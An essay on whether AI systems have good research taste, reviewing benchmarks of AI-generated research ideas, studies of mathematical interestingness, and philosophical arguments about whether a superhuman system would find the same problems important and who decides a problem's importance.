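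| Measure | All AI ideas | Human papers | GPT-5.4's ideas | Human papers compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the start | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Likely impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

AI ideas scored lower than the human papers on all four measures. The differences in breadth and impact held in all 12 fields except mathematics. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose ideas were in areas as highly cited as those of the human papers, but its ideas were more alike than those of any other model. If better models favor the same promising areas, many agents could end up working on much the same thing.

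Some of these measures are weak. A paper can cite another in passing and be about something else, so human papers would lie further from the starting point even if human researchers were no more adventurous. The impact measure is also crude, with a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations when Tang and Yang tried it on human papers.

Tang and Yang had a language model separate each idea into a research question and one or more methods, and check both against the five original papers. The most important result for problem choice is that only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. The agents almost always kept the existing question in the natural sciences and engineering, but changed it more often in sociology and business. By these figures, agents mostly work on problems that people have already chosen. Starting from five closely related papers may well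 encourage that, and an agent with a whole library and no starting point could behave differently.

### Newer models and trained proposers

The newest models tested do better than older or smaller ones, but on a narrower task. In *rTaste*, an agent reads a paper and proposes five inexpensive first experiments. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models met the test's standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper. Having a model work as a team of researchers instead of a single one did not measurably improve its proposals. Because language models audited the proposals, these results are better evidence of differences between models than of how any of them compares with a good scientist.

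Scientific Judge was also used to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. For each starting paper, Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas for follow-up work. Scientific Judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time.

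When the developers repeated the training with an ordinary model in place of Scientific Judge, the panel still preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not come from learning about citations. No person judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

One small trial tested AI proposals in a real selection process. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 40 proposals, chose the best two themselves, and entered them in the first selection round for Anthropic's Fellows Program without disclosing that an AI had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, in the middle of a field of proposals by professional safety researchers. Nobody noticed that a model had written either of them. The experiment shows that a model can write a respectable proposal, but people had to pick it out of the 40.

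### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Reading a proposal is a poor way to judge a research idea compared with carrying it out. In earlier studies, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model, and reviewers then scored the finished projects.

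The AI ideas lost their lead after the work was done. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that their overall score fell by 1.98 points on a ten-point scale, while that of the human ideas fell by 0.63. Excitement scores fell by 1.76 for the AI ideas and barely changed for the human ones. Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards they rated the AI ideas slightly less effective, at 4.13 against 4.78, although this difference is not statistically significant.

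The most likely explanation is that, until there are results, reviewers can only guess whether a proposed method will work, and a fluent proposal makes them guess more favourably. This counts against both the AI ideas and the expert reviewers who had preferred them. It also fits the blind review by Zhong and colleagues, in which the proposals were nearly as well presented as the human papers but seemed much less likely to succeed. Every model in TASTE is newer than those that wrote these ideas, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a model from late 2026.

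### Interesting mathematics

Computers can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving, so most tests of AI taste in mathematics compare models with people. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some university mathematics to rate, from 0 to 100, how interesting and how difficult a set of school competition problems were, and put the same questions to 12 language models. The researchers also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

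The models' average interest ratings were quite close to people's, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation in the human averages, depending on the model. Ratings from half of the human participants accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the set contained only 18 problems, including two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?".

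The models seemed to find problems interesting for different reasons than people did. For a typical person, difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest. For the reasoning models, it accounted for 90% or more, so the harder a problem was, the more interesting they almost always rated it. That works well enough on competition problems, but a researcher who followed the same rule would pick hard problems whether or not anybody needed the answer.

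Individual models also failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues compared the distribution of each model's ratings with the human distribution. GPT-5's distribution was more than twice as far from the human one as two halves of the human group were from each other. The closest single model was Mistral 7B, which is small and weak at mathematics by current standards. The pooled ratings of several models matched the human distribution about as well as another group of people's ratings would.

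A more ambitious approach is to have a program learn its own measure of what is interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts from a few simple concepts and builds new ones from them by fixed rules. For instance, it can take the relation "x times z equals y", require only that some such z exists, and so define "x divides y". It can also state conjectures and send them to an automatic prover.

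Most of the concepts a program can form in this way are useless, so it needs a measure of interestingness to decide which to develop further. Older systems used handwritten rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead had a language model write many small scoring programs, tested each one in FERMAT, and asked the model to improve the best. The resulting measures led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than the handwritten rules did.

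A "discovery" here means a concept on a list of well-known human ones. The program earns a point for each listed concept it reaches and nothing for any other, even a valuable one that no mathematician had ever thought of.

*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to find conjectures that would reorganise a whole area of mathematics. The system proposes conjectures in promising areas, rates them for depth, novelty and significance, and translates them into the proof language Lean. All 20 candidates passed formal checks that a statement is properly formed, isn't already in Lean's library, and can't be proved immediately by a standard automatic method. Many pointless statements would also pass these checks. Only the ratings address whether a conjecture matters, and they aren't based on any outside standard.

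Mathematicians who test AI have not found a better way to measure how well it chooses problems. First Proof gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has experts grade the proofs. In its June 2026 round, at least one of the four systems tested produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. But Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things. They tested proofs because they knew how to grade them, and they write that they have no concrete proposals for an experiment that would measure the other skills.

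### The trouble with the yardsticks

A benchmark scored by agreement with people cannot recognise a judge who is better than people. TASTE's figures make it possible to estimate how soon this becomes a problem. Suppose the researchers in a field have a shared view of each pair of proposals, and that each researcher, independently, sides with it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both side with the shared view or both depart from it:

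*agreement = p² + (1 − p)²*

If agreement is 77%, *p* is about 0.87. A model that had perfectly learned the field's shared view would therefore score about 87%, well above the human 77%. But now take a model that always knows which proposal is really better, and suppose that the shared view is wrong for a fraction *s* of the pairs. The model then loses points wherever the field is mistaken:

*score of a perfect judge = p − s × (2p − 1)*

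Once the field is wrong about more than 13% of the pairs, the perfect judge scores lower than a human researcher. At 20% it scores about 72%, so its taste would appear slightly worse than human. The calculation simplifies by treating all researchers as equally reliable and all pairs as equally hard. Still, an error rate of 13% is plausible in a field where few projects ever have a clear outcome, especially if its researchers share biases.

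Most of current models' disagreement with researchers still looks like error. A judge with better taste than ours would not change its mind when the order of two proposals was swapped, or prefer the one that answered the question more directly after being told to ignore directness.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* reports a test in which eight models read the context of a research paper and chose which direction to pursue next. Sometimes a model's choice depended on the order of the options, but other times it consistently preferred a direction that the paper's authors had not recommended. Different models often had the same preferences, and simple measures of text similarity did not explain them. The models may share a bias from their training data, or they may have noticed something that the authors missed. Comparing the models' choices with the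 authors' cannot show which explanation is right, and asking more experts would help only if they did not share the authors' blind spots.

Tests scored by outcomes don't have this problem, because a model that forecasts better than people will score higher than people. But these tests are only as good as the outcome they measure. Citations reward work on topics where many researchers are already active, so a model can score well by favouring conventional work. The risk grows when developers train on the measure, as they did with Scientific Thinker. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A system trained to maximise predicted citations is rewarded for proposing what its judge predicts will be popular. If AI systems come to write and cite a large share of papers, citation counts will increasingly reflect their taste.

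Carrying out the ideas is a better test, and it should become easier as agents take over more of the experimental work that the 43 experts had to do themselves. It can show whether a method works or a conjecture is true, but not whether either deserved the effort. A system much more capable than its human judges might well disagree with them about that.

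## Would a superhuman system find the same problems important?

If people and a superhuman system disagreed about which problems deserve work, one side might be mistaken, or both might be choosing sensibly from different starting points. Nobody has yet built a system that clearly chooses problems better than the best scientists, so arguments about what such a system would choose come mostly from two other debates, over whether intelligent aliens would share our science and over what automation will do to mathematics.

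### The case for convergence

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could talk to intelligent aliens because they would think much as we do. He reasoned that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones.

Even a superhuman system exploring mathematics would have to ignore almost everything it could prove. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows how fast the number of provable statements can grow. Joining every pair of *k* true statements with "and" gives roughly *k*² new ones. Repeating the step gives *k*⁴, then *k*⁸, and after ten rounds the exponent is 1,024, but nearly all of these statements are worthless.

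Minsky's next premise is that evolution and learning try simple ideas before complicated ones. His last premise, sparseness, is that a simple, useful idea usually has no close relatives that are also simple. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow had run the simplest possible computer programs one after another. Among the first few thousand, some just stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string one symbol longer each time.

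Sparseness holds because there are far fewer short rules than patterns. Only about 2,000 rules can be written in ten bits or fewer, while the number of patterns a thousand bits long has more than 300 digits. Hardly any pattern therefore follows from a short rule, and slightly changing one that does almost always produces a pattern that needs a much longer rule. Minsky's example is a number system that skips 4. If 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making the whole system consistent again only gives the old numbers new names.

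Minsky called his own arguments very weak, and a few thousand tiny programs are a small sample. More importantly, species that share ideas may not care about the same problems. Two species that can count need not both care whether there are infinitely many twin primes. Minsky conceded that his reasoning might cover only the early stages of a mind's development, and that beyond them we might be unable to sympathise with what aliens "come to regard as important". He gives good reasons to expect different minds to start with similar ideas, but few to expect them to choose the same problems at the frontier of research.

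Different minds might also find the same problems important because they need the same tools. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as better technology. A system built to cure diseases and one built to map galaxies would both value cheap energy, faster computers and better statistics. The same physics limits both, so they would run into many of the same obstacles.

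This argument is stronger for broad aims than for particular problems. The galaxy mapper has no use for a malaria vaccine unless it also cares about people or depends on them. Even systems with the same need may study different questions. In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) raises the possibility that aliens could develop technologies without any theory of how they work. Likewise, an AI system that could predict which alloys will be strong might never investigate why they are strong.

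A speaker at the Collège de France proposed that computers able to prove interesting theorems will have to make their own value judgements, and that these judgements, like ours, will reflect objective properties of the network of mathematical statements. The first claim is plausible, because a prover has to decide which intermediate results to pursue. But theorems are tools for proving other theorems, and the same theorem may save one prover a lot of work and another very little, even though both are exploring the same network.

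### The case for divergence

In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher starts from the premise that science is an interaction between nature and those who investigate it. Aliens would face the same nature, but with different bodies, senses and societies. He also assumes that these differences shape what inquirers study. A species that lived under permanent cloud would have little reason to begin astronomy, and one that never fell ill would have no medicine.

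The questions researchers ask also depend on their concepts, which can differ even between neighbouring university departments. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh gives the example of the QR algorithm in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. The algorithm splits a table of numbers into two factors, Q and R, multiplies them in the opposite order, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the results settle towards the table's eigenvalues, which many calculations in science and engineering require. Pure mathematicians know the same factorisation as a theorem about choosing coordinates, but in their language reversing the order makes little sense. They did not discover the algorithm, and very few of those Venkatesh asked had heard of it.

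Rescher's conclusion that we could not gain intellectual access to the science of remote aliens is much stronger than his premises support. An experienced mathematician can translate between the two versions of the factorisation fairly quickly, so people can understand a question that their own concepts would not have led them to ask. People have also built instruments that detect radio waves and X-rays, which suggests that the senses limit what a science studies first more than what it can eventually study.

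Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, argues from history that alien science would diverge from ours. A symbol for zero took thousands of years to arrive, and non-Euclidean geometry came two thousand years after Euclid. Swartz thinks aliens are about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven. He regards cases of independent discovery, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, as too few to show that discoveries are inevitable, and notes that Leibniz did not also invent Newton's mechanics.

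One of Swartz's examples, however, shows that different concepts can hide agreement about the world, at least until somebody finds the translation. In the 1920s Schrödinger and Heisenberg produced versions of quantum mechanics with different mathematics, and Swartz imagines two civilisations that each have one version and cannot recognise the other's. But physicists soon proved the two versions equivalent. Swartz admits that history cannot settle the wider question, because both sides cite the same events.

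A superhuman AI would be much less foreign to us than an alien. Today's systems learn from human writing and from data that people collected with human instruments, so they start with human concepts. This weakens the argument that a system with a different body and senses would find different problems important. A superhuman AI would still differ from people in memory, speed and the number of copies that can work at once, and these differences may matter more as systems learn increasingly from their own results.

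### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a theory that shows how such differences could lead to different choices. Gangloff cites it among theories that define interestingness relative to an agent and its history. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), Schmidhuber proposes that observers find something interesting when it helps them to describe what they have seen more briefly. In simplified form:

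*interest = C(old model, data) − C(new model, data)*

Here *C* is the number of bits the observer needs to describe the data with a given model. Both terms use the same data, everything observed so far, so that seeing more does not count as a loss. A blank screen is dull because its description is already short, and random static is dull because no amount of study shortens its description. The observer is interested in data with a pattern that it has not found yet but can learn.

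The following example, with invented figures, compares people with a superhuman system on two topics.

| Invented topic | Bits people need, before and after | People's interest | Bits the system needs, before and after | System's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 → 900 | 100 | 900 → 900 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 → 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 → 3,000 | 2,000 |

People might make progress on topic A while a superhuman system gains nothing, because it already has a short description of the topic. The system might make great progress on topic B by finding a pattern that no human can learn. Each would find the other's topic dull, even though both judge interest by how much progress they make. Choosing different problems therefore doesn't prove that they have different values. A teacher may likewise find long division dull when a pupil doesn't, and still think it important.

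The theory explains curiosity better than importance. A new vaccine may save a million lives while hardly shortening anybody's description of the world. The theory applies most directly to problems that a researcher pursues for their own sake, and a system could work on a problem for people's benefit without being curious about it.

One mathematical result suggests that ideal observers would converge, but it does not show that real ones would choose the same problems. Changing the programming language used to write descriptions changes the length of the shortest possible description by at most a fixed amount, however large the data. Two ideal compressors would therefore nearly agree about a large enough body of data. But no program can find the shortest description in every case, and real observers have limited time and memory, so their choice of problems depends on the descriptions they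 have now. An observer that had the shortest description of everything could make no further progress, so by Schmidhuber's formula it would find nothing interesting.

### Learnable by whom?

Edward Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness relative to an observer in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system is open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to the observer. The products are novel if an observer who stopped learning would find later ones harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict.

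A superhuman system can stop being open-ended to human observers without slowing down. If it moves on to problems too far beyond human understanding, its work will still be novel to people, but they will no longer be able to learn from it and it will look random to them. The same work might still be open-ended to another AI system. Predicting that a system will keep making interesting discoveries is therefore incomplete without specifying who will find them interesting.

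People lose less if somebody can divide the work into steps they can learn. Suppose people can grasp a rough version of the pattern in topic B, and it shortens their description from 5,000 bits to 4,600. By Schmidhuber's measure, this version would be worth 400 bits to them. The system already needs only 3,000 bits, so it would gain nothing from working it out. A purely curious system would have no reason to look for such a version, so people would need it to have some other goal, such as helping them understand.

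Developers could make human interest part of the goal from the start. Gangloff suggests that a system exploring mathematics could use the preferences mathematicians share as its default and adapt them slightly to the community it works for. That would keep its output relevant to people, but the system might miss discoveries that people would come to value only later.

### When proof becomes cheap

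In *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Woit (2022) quotes a thought experiment from Venkatesh's essay *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research*. A program called Alephzero teaches itself school and college mathematics, then works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians everywhere can run copies of it on their own computers. Venkatesh asks what would happen over the following decade.

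One likely effect concerns theorems that mathematicians value because they save work, which was also Poincaré's measure of a fact's importance. Roughly:

*value as a tool = number of uses × work saved per use*

If every proof took a thousandth of the work it takes now, every theorem would save a thousandth of the work it did before. The ranking would change only if the savings shrank unevenly or people began to use some theorems more than others. So easier proof does not by itself imply new priorities, because the effect depends on which kinds of work become easier.

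Venkatesh's later essay gives reasons to expect the change to be uneven. He compares his solution to a competition problem with that of AlphaProof, an AI prover from DeepMind. The problem is to find the whole numbers *a* and *b* for which a certain greatest common divisor eventually stops changing. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by one prime number at a time, a standard method that lets mathematicians use most of ordinary school algebra. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders after division by *ab* + 1, in effect dealing with all of that number's prime factors at once. Because *ab* + 1 is usually not prime, some of the familiar algebra fails.

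Venkatesh suggests that arithmetic with primes stands out to mathematicians partly because it suits human psychology, and that there is no particular reason for it to suit a machine's limits. This is only one problem chosen by people, so it shows a difference in method rather than in taste. But a system that gets less help from a concept has less reason to work on problems about it. Venkatesh also mentions an elaborate theory in one of his papers that was used to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He and his co-authors would not have developed the theory if a machine could have told them the answer.

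Choices made to simplify hand calculation sometimes prove useful later for other reasons. Heinrich Weber, who did long calculations by hand, preferred a redundant set of functions to a more elegant single one because they gave simpler numbers. In one case, his functions lead to the equation *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2 = 0, while the elegant one leads to an equation with coefficients of up to 15 digits. Modern computers make this advantage almost worthless. Yet in 1952 Kurt Heegner used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until others had proved the same result in different ways. A machine that did not need Weber's simpler numbers might have missed Heegner's proof, but it could still have proved the theorem another way.

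If proofs became easy to produce, mathematicians could also find out whether a conjecture is true without learning why. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls an argument by Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine that could decide any mathematical problem. Rav held that proofs also carry methods, constructions and links to other problems, which a bare verdict would not provide. With such a machine, a conjecture that mattered only because other results depended on it would lose its central place once the machine decided it, while one whose proof was likely to bring new methods would remain important.

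Difficulty would also become a poorer guide. The reasoning models that Mishra and colleagues tested almost always rated harder problems as more interesting. If a stronger system did the same, it would rate problems that are hard for people as less interesting once it could solve them easily, and it would move on to others.

### Three possible outcomes

A superhuman system might choose *the same problems sooner*, working on questions that people already have or would have reached. It might choose *different but intelligible problems*, which people would not have picked but can learn to see the point of. Or it might choose *unintelligible problems*, whose point people could never learn to see. The outcome can differ between fields, and a single system could produce all three.

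Where people set the purpose and can check the result, as in medicine, a superhuman system would most likely work on the same problems as people but reach them sooner. In research done for its own sake, a system that knows much more than people would probably choose differently, because it would have nothing left to learn from topics that still interest them. It is much less certain whether people would still be able to understand its choices.

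One topic has already moved from people to machines and remained at least partly understandable. In the early twentieth century, many American mathematicians studied how few axioms are enough to define structures such as groups. Interest had faded by about 1930 but revived with electronic computers, which were better suited to these questions than people were. A program called OTTER later proved that a single equation is enough to define a group. Anyone with some algebra can understand the result, but the steps of the roughly 30-line proof are very hard to follow. Few people have much interest in the result, and Venkatesh says he could never use the definition in a course.

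Venkatesh thinks machines could rewrite mathematical language so completely that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand each other without great effort. There are precedents. David Mumford recalled that two leading geometers, Zariski and Serre, were really doing the same thing in totally different languages. But translation is not always complete. Venkatesh took nine properties of a classical function and tried to derive each naturally in two modern branches of mathematics. In each branch, he found no natural derivation for three of the properties, and one property had none in either branch.

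To tell the outcomes apart, researchers could have a system choose problems and keep its list secret, since people might otherwise copy it. Years later, they could check how many of the problems people had taken up on their own. They could also test the learnability condition by teaching experts about the system's earlier choices and seeing whether they predict its later ones better. Finally, they could check whether solutions to the system's chosen problems are useful for something people can verify, such as proving older conjectures or making better predictions.

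| What is happening | Do people later choose the same problems? | Do experts learn to predict its choices? | Do the solutions prove useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problems sooner | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Different but intelligible problems | Rarely | Yes, with study | Yes |
| Unintelligible problems | Rarely | No | Yes, though people can't see why |
| Poor taste | Rarely | Either | No |

The usefulness test is essential because, without it, problems people cannot understand look the same as bad ones. Poor taste is the simpler explanation for the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested, since reviewers also rated their proposals lower. Being able to predict a system's choices is not enough to show that it has good taste, since experts could easily learn to predict one that always picked the longest problem statement. The usefulness test can still miss results that matter only for their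 own sake, since these may never help with anything else.

Comparing independently built systems would show where any difference from human judgement comes from. If the systems disagreed with people but agreed with each other, the cause would more likely be something that comes with greater ability, or a real feature of the subject. If they also disagreed with each other, that would support Barkeshli and colleagues, who liken the history of mathematics to that of life, where natural laws constrain what can happen but chance decides a great deal. Current language models cannot provide this evidence, because they all learned from much the same human writing. A program that started from rules alone, as Minsky's did, would be a cleaner test if its developers recorded every idea it found useful, not only those that people already had.

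## Is a problem's importance discovered or decided?

Suppose a scientist and a superhuman system agree on every fact about two problems, including the chance of a solution, its cost and its consequences, but still disagree about which problem matters more. If importance is a further fact, at least one of them is mistaken, and the scientist is more likely to be wrong. If importance depends on what someone cares about, there may be no mistake to find, and more intelligence would not make them agree.

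The case that importance is discovered is easiest to make in mathematics. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, argues that the concepts worth having are the "natural kinds" of mathematics, groupings that exist whether or not anybody has named them. To show how easy it is to invent a concept that isn't a natural kind, he defines the "Goedecke set" as all the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The number 25 belongs, because 2 + 5 = 7. But in base 8 the same number is written as 31, and 3 + 1 = 4 is not prime. Membership depends on our counting in tens, which we probably do because we have ten fingers, so one can criticise the set without appealing to taste.

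Countless concepts don't depend on how we write numbers, and most of them are worthless, so this independence isn't enough to make a concept important. A concept that ties a subject together is valuable to anyone who wants to understand the subject, but its value depends on someone wanting to.

A middle position is that importance depends on people's concerns, but people are often wrong about which problems they should solve to address those concerns. Someone who wants fewer children to die of malaria might wrongly think that a new vaccine matters more than better bed nets. If so, a superhuman AI could correct many of our judgements about importance, but it could correct the concerns themselves only by showing that they rest on false beliefs.

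### Braverman's argument

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people have to decide what mathematics is worth. Braverman, a professor at Princeton, published the essay in December, after AI systems had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. Mathematicians used to leave most judgements of value to what he calls a scoreboard, on which a result counted if it served an established goal or broke a notorious barrier. Machines can now break the barriers, so he thinks mathematicians must make these judgements openly. His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

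1. Theorems get their significance from the value people assign to them.
2. A machine cannot decide what matters to people.
3. Deciding which theorems matter therefore remains human work.

In support of the first premise, Braverman points out that all true theorems are equally true and that most have no direct practical use, so neither truth nor usefulness can rank most of them. But theorems differ in how much other mathematics rests on them and in how many branches their proofs connect, and these are facts about mathematics. Gangloff's weights for such features predicted fairly well which theorems mathematicians single out, so mathematicians may value those theorems because they support and connect other mathematics.

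Somebody still has to decide that connecting two branches of mathematics counts for more than, say, being surprising. So a weaker version of the premise holds: people decide what counts in a theorem's favour. How well a theorem meets that standard is a factual matter, which a machine may judge better than we do.

Braverman replies to the charge that mathematicians are moving the goalposts by valuing proofs less now that machines can produce them. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he says, nobody would blame appraisers for gold losing its value by dinner. The comparison works for gold's price, but gold would still conduct electricity as well as before. Similarly, a proof that anyone can get for a few dollars will earn its author less admiration, but having the answer may matter as much as ever.

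### Where outcomes fix most of the importance

The first premise is about theorems, and it is much less plausible for medicine or engineering. A treatment for sleeping sickness matters to patients whatever value researchers assign to the problem. Its importance still depends on somebody caring whether the patients live, but nearly everybody does, so most of the remaining disputes are factual.

Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, propose the fair-share principle, under which each disease's share of the world's research resources should match its share of human suffering. A disease that causes nine times as much suffering as another should get nine times the money. Actual spending seems to have been very different, as Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, mentions an estimate that diseases responsible for 90% of the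 world's burden of disease get only 10% of the resources for health research. Anyone who accepts the principle can derive much of a medical research agenda from measurements of suffering, which a superhuman AI could presumably make better than people.

The principle is a judgement about fairness, though, and it doesn't account for tractability. Suppose researchers are close to curing the rarer disease, so that a million pounds spent on it would prevent ten times as much suffering as the same money spent on the other. Someone who wants to relieve as much suffering as possible would break the rule, while someone who thinks patients with a stubborn disease are owed an equal effort would keep it. They could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how to spend the money.

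### A machine that knows what interests us

Braverman's second premise, that a machine cannot decide what matters to us, can be read in two ways. To decide something can mean to find it out, as when a doctor decides whether a bone is broken, or to settle it by choice, as when a parliament decides on a tax.

If deciding which problems matter means finding out which ones do, the premise may well be false. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, describes a machine that would refute the premise. He starts with a computer, or a monkey, that lists every possible conjecture in alphabetical order and derives theorems from the axioms without regard to their meaning. Hardly anyone would find that disturbing. He then supposes that the machine is very smart. It understands its results and explains them beautifully. It has a good sense of what we find interesting and mostly works on that. It answers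 many of our most pressing questions and asks many more fundamental ones.

Current models are some way from this, as their poor results on Baig and colleagues' benchmark show. But nothing in Litt's description looks impossible, and people can also be wrong about their own judgement. They may be poor at predicting what they would think if they knew much more.

Litt thinks such a machine would still leave a need for human mathematicians, because it would not in itself produce human understanding of its answers. That is a good reply for anyone who values human understanding, but it doesn't support Braverman's conclusion, because the machine could still choose which mathematics people have to understand.

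Predicting people's judgement is also not entirely neutral, because someone has to choose which judgement to predict. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, argues that the incentives mathematicians have set up don't match the values they profess. His example is a petition warning that mathematicians may be "forced to abruptly abort" a project when a language model proves the same result, even if their own approach might have brought new insights. Sussman asks who would force them. If mathematicians rewarded understanding as much as they praise it, a second proof with new ideas would still be worth finishing. A machine trained on prizes and appointments might predict that mathematicians care most about being first, while one trained on their essays would predict that they care about understanding. Both predictions would be partly right, and mathematicians would still have to decide which of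 the two values they want to act on.

People also change their minds when they talk. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed more after discussing their differences, so a perfect prediction of what people think now could be a poor guide to what they would think after a discussion. Different conversations might lead them to different views.

If deciding means settling the question, the premise is much stronger, because it is then about authority and no advance in AI can refute it. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision is the patient's. Braverman seems to have this sense of deciding in mind. He is happy for AI to help explore and evaluate questions, but he calls his point "categorical" and humans "the ultimate reference point".

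It also proves less, because people may have the right to decide what matters to them and still use that right badly. Someone who believes that importance is a fact can accept that only we decide what matters *to us*, and still hold that the machine knows better than we do what matters. To rule that out, Braverman needs the first premise, which is sound only in its weaker form.

### Whose concerns count?

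Braverman's "us" covers people who want different things from mathematics. He mentions some who care most about understanding, and others who treat the subject as a competitive sport or value it for joy, education or applications. Understanding is also the goal that 25 Fields medallists put first in a declaration that September. Braverman would let the community decide how to combine these aims. Litt sees no consensus on goals. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries, but somebody who does mathematics for the sport could hardly agree.

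*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) adds that even a shared list of great problems is a product of its time. In Kasirzadeh's "checklist model", mathematics progresses by proving the items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. The alternative is an open-ended model in which people are still negotiating what mathematics is for. An AI system that worked through the checklist would be acting on the judgement of the people who wrote the list.

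People outside mathematics also have a stake. Braverman puts the academic research community in the United States at roughly 8,000 people, and the rest of society helps to pay for their work. In 1963 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how a society should choose between whole fields of science. Weinberg, whose essays appear in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, complained that governments rely on panels of specialists who share the same enthusiasms, so that "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same".

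He therefore separated internal criteria, which experts in a field can apply, from external criteria, which need a wider view. The internal criteria are whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are competent. The external criteria are technological merit (the field's value for some worthwhile technical aim), scientific merit (how much it illuminates neighbouring fields) and social merit (its relevance to human welfare and values).

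Weinberg used the criteria to grade five fields. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and high marks for nearly everything else. High-energy physics, which studies the smallest particles of matter, had excellent people and plenty to do, but he found it remote from the rest of science and saw essentially no use for it in technology. He rated nuclear energy highly, but admitted he was biased because it was his own field.

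Most of these criteria require forecasts. Judging whether a field is ripe means predicting what more work would achieve, and judging its value to neighbouring fields means predicting how much it will improve our understanding of them. Weinberg called even the decision to do research a matter of tactics once a society has chosen a goal. A government with $200 million to slow population growth in India could study fertility or hand out existing contraceptives, and it should do whichever would work better. Social merit is different because somebody has to decide what is worth wanting. Weinberg considered it the most controversial criterion.

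In *Two Open Letters* (1964), the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Alvin Weinberg accepted the same external criteria and still disagreed. Weisskopf, who had directed the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, argued that the structure of protons and neutrons could hardly be remote from science, since all matter depends on them. Weinberg answered that few other fields were waiting for the results, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom had been holding up all of physical science.

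Weinberg and Weisskopf disagreed partly about how much other fields would come to need particle physics, which a good enough forecaster could have told them. But Weisskopf also thought that a deeper view of matter and space was worth having even if most scientists never used it. Weinberg granted that such discoveries would be "intellectual gems", but said that he would be at least as pleased to learn which protein in the brain stores memories. Forecasting could not have settled which of these discoveries was worth more.

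### Well-ordered science

Weinberg declined to say how a society should order its values. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed an answer, which he calls well-ordered science. In one formulation, which Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote, science is well ordered when an ideal conversation "embodying all human points of view" would endorse its choice of problems.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* describes how the conversation would go. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts, hear what others need and revise their views. They agree on which issues to address and how much weight to give each. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of success, and an arbitrator uses the weights and estimates to draw up possible research agendas for the participants to vote on.

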